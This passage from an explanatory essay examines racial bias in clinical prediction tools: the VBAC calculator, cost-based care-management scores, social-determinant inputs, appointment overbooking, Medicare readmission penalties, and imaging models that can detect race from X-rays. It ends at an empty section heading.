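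A second criticism is that the score can become a "self-fulfilling prophecy", as Bervell, Hsiao and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Elimination of Race from VBAC Calculators*, a guide for New York City's health department. A doctor who sees a low score may perform a caesarean earlier in a labour that seems likely to fail, which is then recorded as a failure. Or the doctor may advise against attempting a vaginal birth. Only attempted vaginal births are labelled as successes or failures, so nobody learns which of the discouraged women would have succeeded.

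However, the score can't have caused the original gap. The MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* page dates the births behind the calculator to 1999 to 2002, years before the calculator existed. Doctors at the time could see a woman's race but not her score. Feedback from the score could only have sustained an existing gap, and would appear only in later data.

The one direct test of this feedback, *MFMU TOLAC Calculator* (2022), covered only 204 attempts at vaginal birth after caesarean, at a hospital that was gradually adopting the score. Success rates did not differ significantly between women whose doctors had calculated a score and women whose doctors had not (p = 0.32), but a sample this size could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. The study also compared having any score with having none, whereas the concern is about low scores.

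### What changed after 2021

In 2021 the MFMU Network replaced the calculator with one that leaves out race. Its researchers refitted the model to 11,687 women from the same registry, 74% of whom gave birth vaginally. The new model uses age, height, weight before pregnancy, earlier vaginal births and whether labour had stalled before the last caesarean, and adds drug treatment for chronic high blood pressure. Its c statistic is 0.75, the same as the old calculator's, and predicted chances matched observed rates overall.

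Later comparisons agree that the revised calculator ranks patients at least as well as the old one. *Validation of the Revised Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network Vaginal Birth after Cesarean* (Syed, McFadden and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 457 patients at a community hospital. The c statistic was 0.74 for the old version and 0.75 for the new one, and the new one was better calibrated. Only about 37 of the patients were Black, too few to show whether the new version is well calibrated for Black women.

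Bervell and colleagues cite a study of 302 attempts at vaginal birth after caesarean. Among women who succeeded, the old calculator would have given an unfavourable score to 43.9% of Black women and 44.6% of Hispanic women. The version without race would have done so for 12.1% and 9.5%. But any change that raises scores will lower these percentages, even if the new scores are too high. A fair test would also count the women who scored well but whose attempts failed.

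National success rates are better evidence of whether the old terms were right. *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) reports the rates in the table. The odds relative to white women are calculated from those rates, and the last column shows how the 2007 equation changed a woman's predicted odds.

| Group | Attempts that succeeded | Odds relative to white women | Multiplier in the 2007 calculator |
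| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 77.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Hispanic | 75.0% | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Asian | 71.0% | 0.72 | 1 |
| Black | 67.0% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The observed odds are unadjusted, while the multipliers assume equal age, weight and birth history, so the two columns need not match exactly. But the Hispanic term seems to lower predictions far too much, and Asian women had no term although they succeeded less often than Hispanic women. The old term for Black women was closer to the recorded outcomes, so the new calculator probably overestimates some Black women's chances. Other race-unaware models have similarly missed real differences in recorded risk.

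That error is harmful because a failed attempt at vaginal birth is the most dangerous outcome. This harm has to be weighed against the harm of turning away women who wanted to try and would have succeeded. In an analysis Rubashkin cites, 75% of Black women preferred a vaginal birth, compared with 43% of white women.

Success rates for each racial or ethnic group also vary so much between hospitals that a single national term for the group could hardly fit. Adjei, McMillan and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*, studied 910 attempts at an urban hospital, where Asian women had the highest success rate, 81%. In the health system that Foley and colleagues studied, Asian women had the lowest, 58%, though only about 43 of them had made an attempt. Hispanic women in that system had a higher success rate than other women, 77%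 against 68%. Black women had a lower success rate than white women in both places. Chance explains some of the variation, but local practice could explain much of the rest, since the outcome depends partly on the decisions of the doctors on duty.

Removing race from the prediction model doesn't seem to have changed how American women give birth after a caesarean. Hikade and colleagues used an interrupted time series and found no change in attempted or completed vaginal births, overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups (rate ratios 0.99 to 1.04). Foley and colleagues found more attempts in their health system after the change (odds ratio 1.63), with no significant change in the success rate. But they compared 2017–2020 with 2021–2024 without a control group of other hospitals, and vaginal births after caesarean had been rising nationally by about 4% a year for a decade.

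The calculator's score may never have determined many decisions outside the hospitals with cut-offs. About half of rural hospitals don't offer vaginal birth after caesarean at all, and some clinicians had already stopped using the calculator or were entering every patient as white. Rubashkin, in *Patient-Led Approaches to a Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery Calculator*, also found that patients who already know what they want may care little about their predicted chance of success.

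The current version of the calculator, from November 2023, still relies on births from 1999 to 2002. Rubashkin points out that it treats every earlier caesarean as medically necessary, though Black and Hispanic women probably have more unnecessary ones. He adds that weight and high blood pressure partly reflect living conditions, so including them may lower Black and Hispanic women's scores again. Proxies can work this way, but high blood pressure may also make a vaginal birth less likely whatever its cause. *Validation of a new calculator* reports that the average predicted chance of a vaginal birth for Black and Hispanic patients rose from 60% to 69%, which suggests that the remaining effect is much smaller than that of the old race and ethnicity terms.

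### When cost stands in for illness

Some American health systems offer care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, software helps choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the most widely used products. Tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year at the time.

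The researchers had the scores and medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and for those above the 55th percentile, their own doctor decided. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, drugs, procedures and costs, but the developers deliberately excluded race. The label was the patient's total medical cost the following year.

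The exclusion didn't help, as an example of two patients with the same illnesses shows. The white patient sees a specialist and has a planned operation. The Black patient has more trouble getting time off work or transport, or trusts doctors less, or meets doctors who offer less, and so has fewer appointments and fewer, lower-cost claims. In past records, people with few, low-cost claims tended to have low costs the next year too, so the model predicts a low cost for this patient. The prediction is accurate, but the hospital mistakes low cost for good health and gives the programme place to the white patient.

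The records showed the same pattern. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The difference was $1,144 when the specific illnesses were also held constant. Black patients had fewer planned operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the gap.

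With R for the score, C for the next year's cost and H for the number of chronic illnesses, the result was:

average C given R: about the same for Black and white patients

average H given R: higher for Black patients

In the top 5% of scores, for instance, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A developer who checked calibration by race against the label would have passed the model. Comparing average costs or each group's share of the automatic group would not have revealed the fault either. Black patients had higher average costs than white patients, because they were sicker, and they made up 17.7% of the automatic group but only 12% of the sample. The fault appeared only when the researchers compared illness at the same score. At the automatic threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients'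 diabetes and blood pressure were also worse controlled.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the disparity with a simulation. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure, which is the one most often quoted, measures the disparity. It does not forecast what a better model would do, because the swaps used each patient's actual illnesses that year, which no model can know in advance.

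The researchers then built three models from the same inputs, which did not include race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
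| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, so the right choice of label depends on the programme's purpose. A health system that only wants to cut its bills has some reason to predict cost. Even then, avoidable cost would be a better label, because these programmes work by preventing emergencies and tend to increase spending on ordinary care.

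The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because it comes from diagnoses and so misses illness that no doctor has found. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the count still understates their needs. All three models also rest on the assumption that the sickest patients gain most from a nurse's attention, which the study did not test.

Doctors, who made the final decision for most patients, corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health, whatever their cost score, would have made it 29.2%.

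The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84% in past records. That result doesn't show who later got a nurse, and the improvements were planned for a future version of the product.

Other researchers soon found the problem outside one company's software. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports the same bias in new models trained on a national survey to predict which people would have high costs. Adjusting the models with standard techniques narrowed the difference in health between the Black and white people the models selected. The cause was therefore the practice of using cost as a stand-in for need, which was normal across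 the industry in 2019.

### How far the inputs matter

Obermeyer and colleagues later wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which Manski quotes in his defence of using race. They advise developers to debate the target before the inputs. Race and ZIP code may improve the prediction if the target is right, but if it is a biased stand-in, the model will be biased "*regardless* of the input variables you include".

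The care-management data support this for race. At the same score, Black patients had 26% more illness than white patients but only 3–4% higher costs, so adding race to the model would have raised their scores slightly, far too little to make up for the extra illness. The model did not use race, but its predictions already reflected the difference in spending through the claims data.

A race term can also do harm when the label is distorted, as in the invented example where many of group B's illnesses went unrecorded. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used age, BMI and race to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a person with diabetes, rather than whether the person had it. The estimates were too low for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, who were less likely to have been diagnosed. The birth calculator had a similar flaw if, as its critics suspect, doctors had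 operated too readily on Black and Hispanic women.

But "regardless" is too strong. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returned to the care-management problem, training simple and complex models to predict cost and then testing how well each predicted who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. Leaving inputs out could make a model both more accurate and fairer by that test. An input should be left out if, given the other inputs, it is associated with the label in one direction and with the outcome that matters in the other. For example, living far from a specialist lowers a patient's bills without improving their health, so a model that predicts cost will use distance to give the patient lower priority for the programme.

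This gives a precise reason to leave out race, but that reason is hard to apply to the birth calculator. No record shows which caesareans were unnecessary, so developers can't tell how much of the recorded gap is real, as was also the case with the fracture scores.

Predictions can also change the outcomes that later models learn from. A low score from the birth calculator may contribute to the caesarean it predicted, which makes the calculator look accurate. A high care-management score can have the opposite effect. The patient gets a nurse, who may keep them out of hospital, so the score looks too high and the next version learns to rank similar patients lower. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for an effect of this kind and ruled out a large one. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists these "intervention effects" and the choice of label as separate obstacles to models that support decisions,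 and changing the label alone won't remove them.

For births, a better target might be the complications a woman faces with a planned caesarean or an attempted vaginal birth, since she and her doctor are trying to compare those risks. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* reports that among Black and Latina women, severe complications were more common after a planned caesarean than after a vaginal birth, while among white women the rates were similar. These results don't justify advising women to attempt a vaginal birth, because failed attempts were counted separately, and Black women whose attempts failed had the highest estimated risk of all. A useful model would have to combine successful and failed attempts and compare them with planned caesareans in similar women.

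## Adding income, housing and neighbourhood to prediction models

Many critics of race terms want models to use the living conditions that race is a proxy for. PREVENT's optional deprivation index and QRISK's postcode score are two attempts at this. Across medicine, adding social information to a model usually makes it only slightly better at ranking patients by risk. Whether the information helps patients depends more on how a hospital uses the prediction.

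### An early success in heart failure

The best-known positive result comes from a 2022 study by Matthew Segar and colleagues, who wanted to replace the heart failure score that adds three points for patients who are not Black. According to The Hospitalist, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 123,634 patients admitted to American hospitals with heart failure. The model predicted deaths in hospital with a c statistic of 0.81 for Black patients and 0.82 for others, compared with 0.69 for both groups with the old score.

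The researchers then added facts about each patient's ZIP code, such as household income, unemployment and schooling. These improved the ranking and the net benefit for Black patients but not for other patients. Five neighbourhood measures were among the twenty strongest predictors for Black patients and together accounted for 11.6% of their risk of dying in hospital. For other patients, the only neighbourhood measure in the top twenty was the share of residents over 65, which accounted for 0.5%.

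Two editors of the journal that published the study wrote that such models make race unnecessary in risk prediction, but the results don't show that neighbourhood data are the reason. Even before neighbourhood data were added, models fitted separately by race ranked patients no better than a single model for everyone, so there was no advantage in ranking for the new data to replace. Segar and colleagues also found adequate calibration in an outside sample of 3,469 patients. This is better evidence than the c statistics that a model can work without race, but it doesn't show that the ZIP codes were responsible.

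### What reviews and larger studies found

*Social determinants of health in electronic health records* (Chen, Tan and Padman, 2020) reviewed 71 studies. All but one of the studies that added area data from outside sources reported minimal improvement. Studies that used data about individual patients reported better predictions of readmission, referral to services and whether patients took their medicine. Some of the difference may come from the choice of outcome, since a person's circumstances affect referral to social services more directly than they affect the risk of stroke.

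A 2021 review of heart disease models by Yuan Zhao and colleagues was more positive. It found that social determinants mostly improved performance. But according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Primary Prevention*, the personal "social determinants" that models used most often were gender and ethnicity. Most heart calculators already include sex and several include ethnicity, so the review is weak evidence about income or housing.

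Bhavsar, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Predicting Risk of Outcomes*, tested a neighbourhood score in Durham, North Carolina. They built models on the records of 90,097 patients and tested them on 122,812. People from poorer neighbourhoods went to hospital sooner for asthma, heart attacks, strokes, influenza and accidents, but adding the score to models based on medical records raised the c statistic by no more than 0.008 for any of the eight outcomes studied.

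Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, linked 42,665 intensive care patients in Boston to three public databases with nearly 1,600 measures of their home areas. Adding these measures did not help the models rank patients by their risk of death or readmission, but it sometimes improved calibration. With area data added to everything in the hospital record, the average calibration error fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for deaths in hospital and from 0.39 to 0.35 for readmissions, though the models also identified fewer of the patients who died or were readmitted. The readmission model was unusable with or without the area data, because only 6% of patients were readmitted and its estimates were off by more than 30 percentage points on average.

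In a study by Yang and colleagues, adding social data to models for Black patients with diabetes significantly improved calibration, false alarms or the share of cases caught in seven comparisons, and significantly worsened one of these measures in seven others. These results are less encouraging than the study's conclusion that social data can help particular groups.

Recent work on readmission fits this pattern. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, predicted readmission or death within six months for 6,207 patients in Florida, using county data and personal facts that software had extracted from doctors' notes. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* covers hospital and emergency visits by people on Medicaid. The one large gain is in Zhang's (2026) study of 3,018 patients, *Leveraging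 a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk*. The table gives c statistics.

| Study and outcome | Without social data | With social data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bhavsar and colleagues, heart attack | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| Bhavsar and colleagues, emergency visit | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| Yang and colleagues, readmission, Boston | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Yang and colleagues, readmission, national sample | 0.60 | 0.60 |
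| Medicaid study, acute care | 0.755 | 0.757 |
| Yeh and colleagues, heart failure with normal pumping strength | 0.586 | 0.603 |
| Yeh and colleagues, heart failure with weak pumping | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| Zhang, readmission | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The gains in the Florida study may be noise. For patients whose hearts pumped normally, adding personal facts alone lowered the c statistic to 0.581, and adding county data then raised it to 0.603. For the other patients, personal facts raised it to 0.649 and county data then lowered it. The first test group had fewer than 300 patients, and Yeh and colleagues reported no confidence intervals.

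Zhang's result is harder to trust. The model without social data scored 0.68, the same as logistic regression in the paper's comparison of algorithms, and the model with social data scored 0.79, the same as the best algorithm. If the two models used different algorithms, some or all of the gain came from that difference. The exclusions Zhang lists also account for only 565 of the 1,565 admissions that dropped out of the study. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* reports that readmission models usually score between 0.60 and 0.70 whatever the algorithm.

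### Why the gains are small

One reason is that poverty can matter a great deal for the people it affects and still have little effect on the c statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Suppose that a fifth of patients are poor and that poverty doubles the risk of readmission, from 5% to 10%. A third of the readmitted patients will be poor, and so will 19% of the rest. Ranking patients by poverty alone then gives a c statistic of only 0.57, because most readmitted patients aren't poor and most poor patients aren't readmitted.

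The medical record often already contains much of the information in social and neighbourhood data. In Durham, it explained 31.2% of the variation in the neighbourhood score, and age, sex, race and insurance alone explained 28.7%. In the Medicaid study, a simple model scored 0.700, and adding measures of each patient's accumulated health risks and how they had changed raised this to 0.755. Area data then added 0.001 and personal social facts another 0.001. Everyone in that study was on a programme for people with low incomes, so income could explain less of the variation between patients.

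*Social determinants of health and hospital readmissions* found the same result with the HOSPITAL score, a common readmission tool. Its explanation is that hardship shows up as worse health, which the score already counts. That is plausible in general but less convincing here, because the study's supplement reports that the social measures were barely correlated with the score's components. The social measures may instead have been weak predictors in this study.

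Social data can contribute to a model's estimates without improving them. Researchers often measure how much each input contributes, and Zhang attributes 36% of one model's predictive power to social factors. But when two inputs carry the same information, the measured contribution can be split between them even if the model predicts no better than it would with one. *Predictive Analysis of Social Determinants of Health in Posterior Cervical Spine Surgery* found that a neighbourhood vulnerability index contributed to estimates of readmission after neck surgery, but adding it didn't improve them.

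Clinical records often leave out individual patients' social circumstances. *Mining Social Determinants of Health for Heart Failure Patient 30-Day Readmission* (2025) used a language model to search clinical notes for them. Only 1.47% of notes specified the patient's social support, and the language model was right about just 11% of those. Patients with good support had roughly 0.58 times the odds of readmission (0.33 to 1.00), so the information seems worth having, but prediction models can't use it when it isn't recorded.

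*Development of a Social Risk Score in the Electronic Health Record* suggests that its model at Johns Hopkins missed many patients with social needs because staff did not routinely screen for those needs. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began requiring hospitals to report how many patients they screened, then dropped the requirement in 2025. Hospitals still have a financial reason to record unstable housing. According to *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*, Medicare's 2025 payment rule counts it as a complication, which can raise what a hospital earns for a stay. Hospitals with more coding staff will probably record more housing problems, so a model could wrongly infer that their patients have worse housing.

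Neighbourhood scores avoid the gaps in records, but they describe places rather than people, so they were a poor guide to personal circumstances in the heart disease data. Yang and colleagues used a national sample that located patients only by the first three digits of their ZIP code, an area that can hold hundreds of thousands of people. Scores also go out of date. Horsfall and colleagues point out that the 2024 update of QRISK uses deprivation data from 2011.

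Data on a person's own circumstances don't always predict health better than data on their neighbourhood. Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality*, linked the records of 2.8 million American primary care patients to census data on their own education, poverty and occupation. The personal data were generally better at predicting death, but neighbourhood measures were better at predicting high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney disease. A neighbourhood can affect health through its food, air and clinics, whatever a resident earns. The diagnoses came from medical records, though, so neighbourhood measures may partly predict who gets diagnosed. The study also didn't test what any of these measures add to a clinical model.

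### Whether social facts can stand in for race

The Durham result shows that a neighbourhood score adds little to a record that includes race. It does not show whether the score could replace race, because nobody tested the score with race removed. Social data can replace race only if they account for the difference in risk between racial groups.

Social circumstances sometimes account for racial differences in death rates. Horsfall and colleagues cite a study of 48,170 Americans in which Black participants had a 60% higher rate of premature death than white participants. Differences in income, food security, education and other social circumstances accounted for the entire gap. Yang and colleagues describe an analysis of 47 studies of prostate cancer. Black men were more likely than white men to die of the disease in studies that took little account of social circumstances, but less likely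 in studies that took more account of them.

Adding social factors has helped less in models that predict risk for individuals. The diabetes model that included income, insurance and food security still made errors that differed by race, and the colorectal cancer model still needed a race term after its developers added education, income and insurance. Downie and colleagues list several heart disease studies in which adding social factors did not improve a risk calculator, and one in which it modestly improved both ranking and calibration for Black participants. The study of premature deaths may have had better results because it predicted a different outcome. Premature death from any cause reflects a lifetime of hardship, while a racial gap in diabetes or colorectal cancer may have causes that a survey of current income can't capture.

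A clinic that wants to add social information to its prediction models wouldn't need a long questionnaire. Cromer, Hysong and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Considerations for using Social Determinants of Health for Disease Prediction*, studied nine chronic diseases and found that income and education generally captured most of the information in a much longer survey. *Patient-Reported Social and Behavioral Determinants of Health and Estimated Risk of Hospitalization* covers 4,685 veterans at high risk of going to hospital, and their own answers improved a model based on their medical records. But income is also the information Americans are least comfortable letting a doctor use, according to the survey described earlier.

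*Incorporating area-level social drivers of health in predictive algorithms* (Foryciarz, Gladish and colleagues, 2025) recommends neighbourhood indices for clinics that can't collect answers from individual patients, because the indices are public and easy to obtain. These are good reasons to test an index, but it can still fail to close a gap between racial groups.

### Offering support to people at high risk

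When a high score brings extra help, wrongly flagging a patient does fairly little harm. A patient wrongly flagged after leaving hospital gets an unnecessary phone call, while a patient the model misses may go home with no way to reach a follow-up appointment. Including social facts directs more help to people whose problems are partly social and can suggest which help to offer. Yang and colleagues note that some health insurers now pay for rides to appointments, which has reduced costs and urgent care visits.

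The benefit of adding social data depends on what the model is trained to predict. If it predicts medical costs, as the care-management software did, more social data could make the model worse for the people it was supposed to find.

Hospitals also use models to find out who needs social services. In *Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models*, a model using medical records identified emergency patients who would need them within 30 days better than a screening questionnaire did (AUC 0.765 against 0.580). The two found similar shares of those patients, 60% and 58%, so either would miss about four in ten. The questionnaire was worse mainly because it wrongly flagged 43% of the people who had no such need, about twice as many as the records model.

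### Overbooking the patients expected to miss appointments

Clinics lose money when patients don't turn up, so some use software to predict who will miss an appointment and book a second patient into the same slot. Social data should help, since transport, work and childcare affect whether someone can come. In *Enhancing surgical efficiency*, a model predicting same-day cancellations of urological surgery improved from an AUC of 62% to 80% after researchers added social factors, although they added data on patients' use of health care at the same time.

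When a clinic double-books patients who are likely to miss their appointments, those who do come may have to wait. Suppose a clinic has 20-minute slots and double-books only patients with a 40% chance of not coming. A patient who comes to a shared slot has a 60% chance of finding the other patient there, and then waits 20 minutes half the time. The average wait is 6 minutes, compared with none for a patient who has a slot alone. If half of the Black patients who attend are in shared slots, and a quarter of the others, Black patients wait 3 minutes on average and other patients 1.5. This difference can arise even if the predictions are perfectly calibrated, because patients who keep their appointments are double-booked along with those who don't.

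In *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2022), Michele Samorani and colleagues used data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments. Scheduling software that minimised the clinic's total cost made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. More accurate predictions of missed appointments don't solve this, and could make it worse by sorting patients more sharply into those who get their own slot and those who share one.

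Leaving race and income out of the model would not fully solve the problem either, because past missed appointments carry some of the same information. Samorani and colleagues instead changed the scheduling goal so that the software also minimised the difference in waiting time between racial groups. In their tests, this removed the gap with no significant increase in cost, but it required data on patients' race.

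A clinic could also use the same predictions to offer patients a lift, a video call or a more convenient time. Including social facts in the model would then help the patients whom overbooking harms.

### Adjusting hospital penalties for poverty

Medicare also uses prediction models to judge hospitals. Since 2012, its Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut payments by up to 3% to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days. For each of several conditions, it calculates:

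excess readmission ratio = hospital's predicted readmissions / readmissions expected at an average hospital with the same patients

The expected number of readmissions accounts for patients' age and illnesses but not their income. Before 2019, a hospital could be penalised if its ratio of actual to expected readmissions was above 1. Suppose that 18% of poor patients are readmitted however good the hospital is, because they can't afford medicine or have nobody at home, and that the formula expects 15.5%. A hospital that treats only poor patients and gives average care would then have a ratio of 18 / 15.5, or 1.16, and could lose money it could have spent on them. Adding poverty to the formula would raise the expected rate to 18% and lower the ratio to 1.

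But the 18% could instead mean that hospitals in poor areas send people home too early, and the same patients would do better elsewhere. The adjusted formula would still predict 18%, so the hospital would avoid a penalty despite giving worse care. Readmission records look the same in both cases, much as the caesarean records did.

In *Patient Characteristics and Differences in Hospital Readmission Rates* (2015), Michael Barnett and colleagues compared the hospitals with the highest and lowest readmission rates. Patient characteristics that Medicare's formula omits, including income, education and difficulty with daily tasks, explained about half of the difference. The rest could reflect differences in care, or in circumstances that the researchers didn't measure.

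Congress chose a compromise in a 2016 law, which took effect in the 2019 fiscal year. Medicare now sorts hospitals into five groups by the share of their patients who are also on Medicaid, and compares each hospital with the median of its own group. The readmission formula still doesn't adjust for poverty, so a hospital doesn't get a better published rate for treating poor patients.

Karen Joynt Maddox and colleagues measured the effect on penalties in *Association of Stratification by Dual Enrollment Status With Financial Penalties* (2019). Penalties fell by about $22 million for the fifth of hospitals with the most patients on Medicaid and rose by about $12 million for the fifth with the fewest. These sums are modest compared with the more than $500 million a year that the programme takes from hospitals, and they don't show whether patients became better or worse off. Like any adjustment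 for poverty, grouping can also excuse worse care. If most hospitals in the poorest group give worse care, the group's median falls, and a hospital can avoid a penalty by being no worse than the others.

### Checking a model across many social groups

A hospital that leaves social data out of a prediction model can still use it to check the model for errors. Most checks compare only race, sex and age. Yang and colleagues also compared patients by neighbourhood and found that their readmission model raised more false alarms for people from areas with low incomes, little schooling or many commuters on public transport. Patients there may be at higher risk of readmission, so the gap is a reason to check the model's calibration but does not by itself prove a fault.

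Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, extended the check to fifteen attributes, including income, insurance, housing, food security and language, across sixteen diseases. They used 12,000 artificial patients for each disease, so they knew which errors they had built in. The models used none of the fifteen attributes as inputs. For each attribute, they measured the largest gap between any two groups in either the share of true cases caught or the share of false alarms. The average gap was 54 percentage points for neighbourhood deprivation, 51 for income and for insurance, 27 for race and 3 for sex.

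Roy and colleagues wrote the link between poverty and illness into the data, so these figures are not evidence that real models fail poor patients more often than Black patients. Their more useful finding is that for 12 of the 15 attributes, the smallest group was too small to reliably detect a gap of the size they observed. The 11-point gap by age, for example, was not statistically significant for any disease, but the smallest age group was so small that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. The smallest combined group, Black patients without insurance, had 30 people. To detect a 5-point gap reliably, a hospital would need more than 8,000 people in each group, so a hospital that finds no problem among its uninsured patients may have too few of them to detect one.

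Finding the cause of a gap was even less reliable. Roy and colleagues built a test for whether an error came from the model's reliance on misleading proxies or from wrong labels. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. But when they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it identified none of the 48 errors caused by misleading proxies and gave no warning of a problem.

In the same study, recalibrating the model separately for each insurance group narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs, while choosing a separate decision threshold for each group narrowed it in all 48. Separate thresholds mean that two patients with the same risk can get different care because one has private insurance and the other has none. A hospital might defend that when allocating scarce places on a support programme. With a drug that has serious side effects, it would mean giving the drug to some patients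 who can expect more harm than good, or withholding it from others it would help.

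## Medical images that reveal race to a model

Roy and colleagues' test for misleading proxies failed when they gave it the wrong list of proxies, and nobody can write such a list for medical images. Computer models can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves, and nobody has fully explained how the models do it. A developer can therefore leave race out of an imaging model's inputs and still build a model that has access to it through the images.

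### Predicting race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, gave the first broad demonstration that models can predict race from medical images. They trained neural networks, which learn their own features from raw data such as pixels, to predict patients' self-reported race. They used chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, and smaller sets of other images. They then tested each chest X-ray network on images from the other two places. The table gives c statistics for predicting race, first from images and then from patient characteristics that might have explained the result.

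| What the model used | c statistic for race |
| --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, same source as the training images | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, a different source | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans, same source | 0.96 |
| Chest CT scans, a different source | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

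Bone density was another possible explanation, because Black patients have denser bones on average. The researchers clipped the brightest pixels, where bone shows, and the networks still scored 0.94 to 0.96, though some bone may have remained visible. The networks scored about the same on patients whose X-rays showed no disease as on all patients.

Degrading the images had surprisingly little effect on how well the network predicted race. Shrinking an X-ray to 160 by 160 pixels left the c statistic above 0.95, and even 4 by 4 pixels gave better results than guessing. In most cases, one ninth of the picture worked almost as well as the whole. The network also predicted race well from images filtered to leave only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team couldn't recognize as X-rays. Heavy blurring had a larger effect, lowering the c statistic to between 0.64 and 0.72.

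Gichoya and colleagues go too far in concluding that proxies do not explain how models predict race from medical images. When they trained a network on data in which every group had the same mix of diseases, its score for predicting race fell to 0.75. They don't discuss the drop in the main text, and it may have happened only because balancing the data left fewer images to learn from. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work that predicted race from the distribution of grey levels alone, and other work that traced much of the signal to technical settings such as the angle of the X-ray. A bedside X-ray of a very sick patient looks different from one taken standing up, so X-rays from groups that more often arrive as emergencies could look different for that reason.

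Other kinds of image give mixed results. Chen and colleagues describe a cancer archive in which the strength of the dye on tissue slides predicts ethnicity, because hospitals stain slides differently and serve different populations. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but race poorly. The race predictions also generalized poorly to other institutions and seemed to come from known differences between the patient groups.

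### Encoding race and relying on it

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race. They write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but their experiments can't support that claim because they did not test whether a network trained to find disease uses race. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue slides, states more carefully that a clinical model could use race if race can be predicted from an image, but that whether it does still has to be tested.

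An imaging network turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called its internal representation. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for the disease. If the twentieth number tends to be higher for Black patients, the network encodes race. But the network relies on race only if that information changes the score, and the twentieth number has no effect on the score if its weight is zero.

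To measure how strongly a network encodes race, researchers freeze it and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict race from the network's internal numbers. To measure how much its disease predictions rely on race, they remove the race information from those numbers and see whether the predictions get worse. Removing any information can reduce accuracy, so careful researchers also remove an arbitrary part of the same size for comparison. Another method, ShorT, is to retrain the disease model to encode race more or less strongly and check whether the performance gap between groups changes too.

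Showing that a model relies on demographic information doesn't show that its predictions are wrong. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts from shared biology. A chest drain is a shortcut. Doctors insert one after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so a network that has learned to spot drains finds patients already under treatment and misses new cases. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tests models for this shortcut. Age involves shared biology, because enlarged hearts are more common in old people, and removing every sign of age may also remove signs of disease.

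### Removing the information, at home and elsewhere

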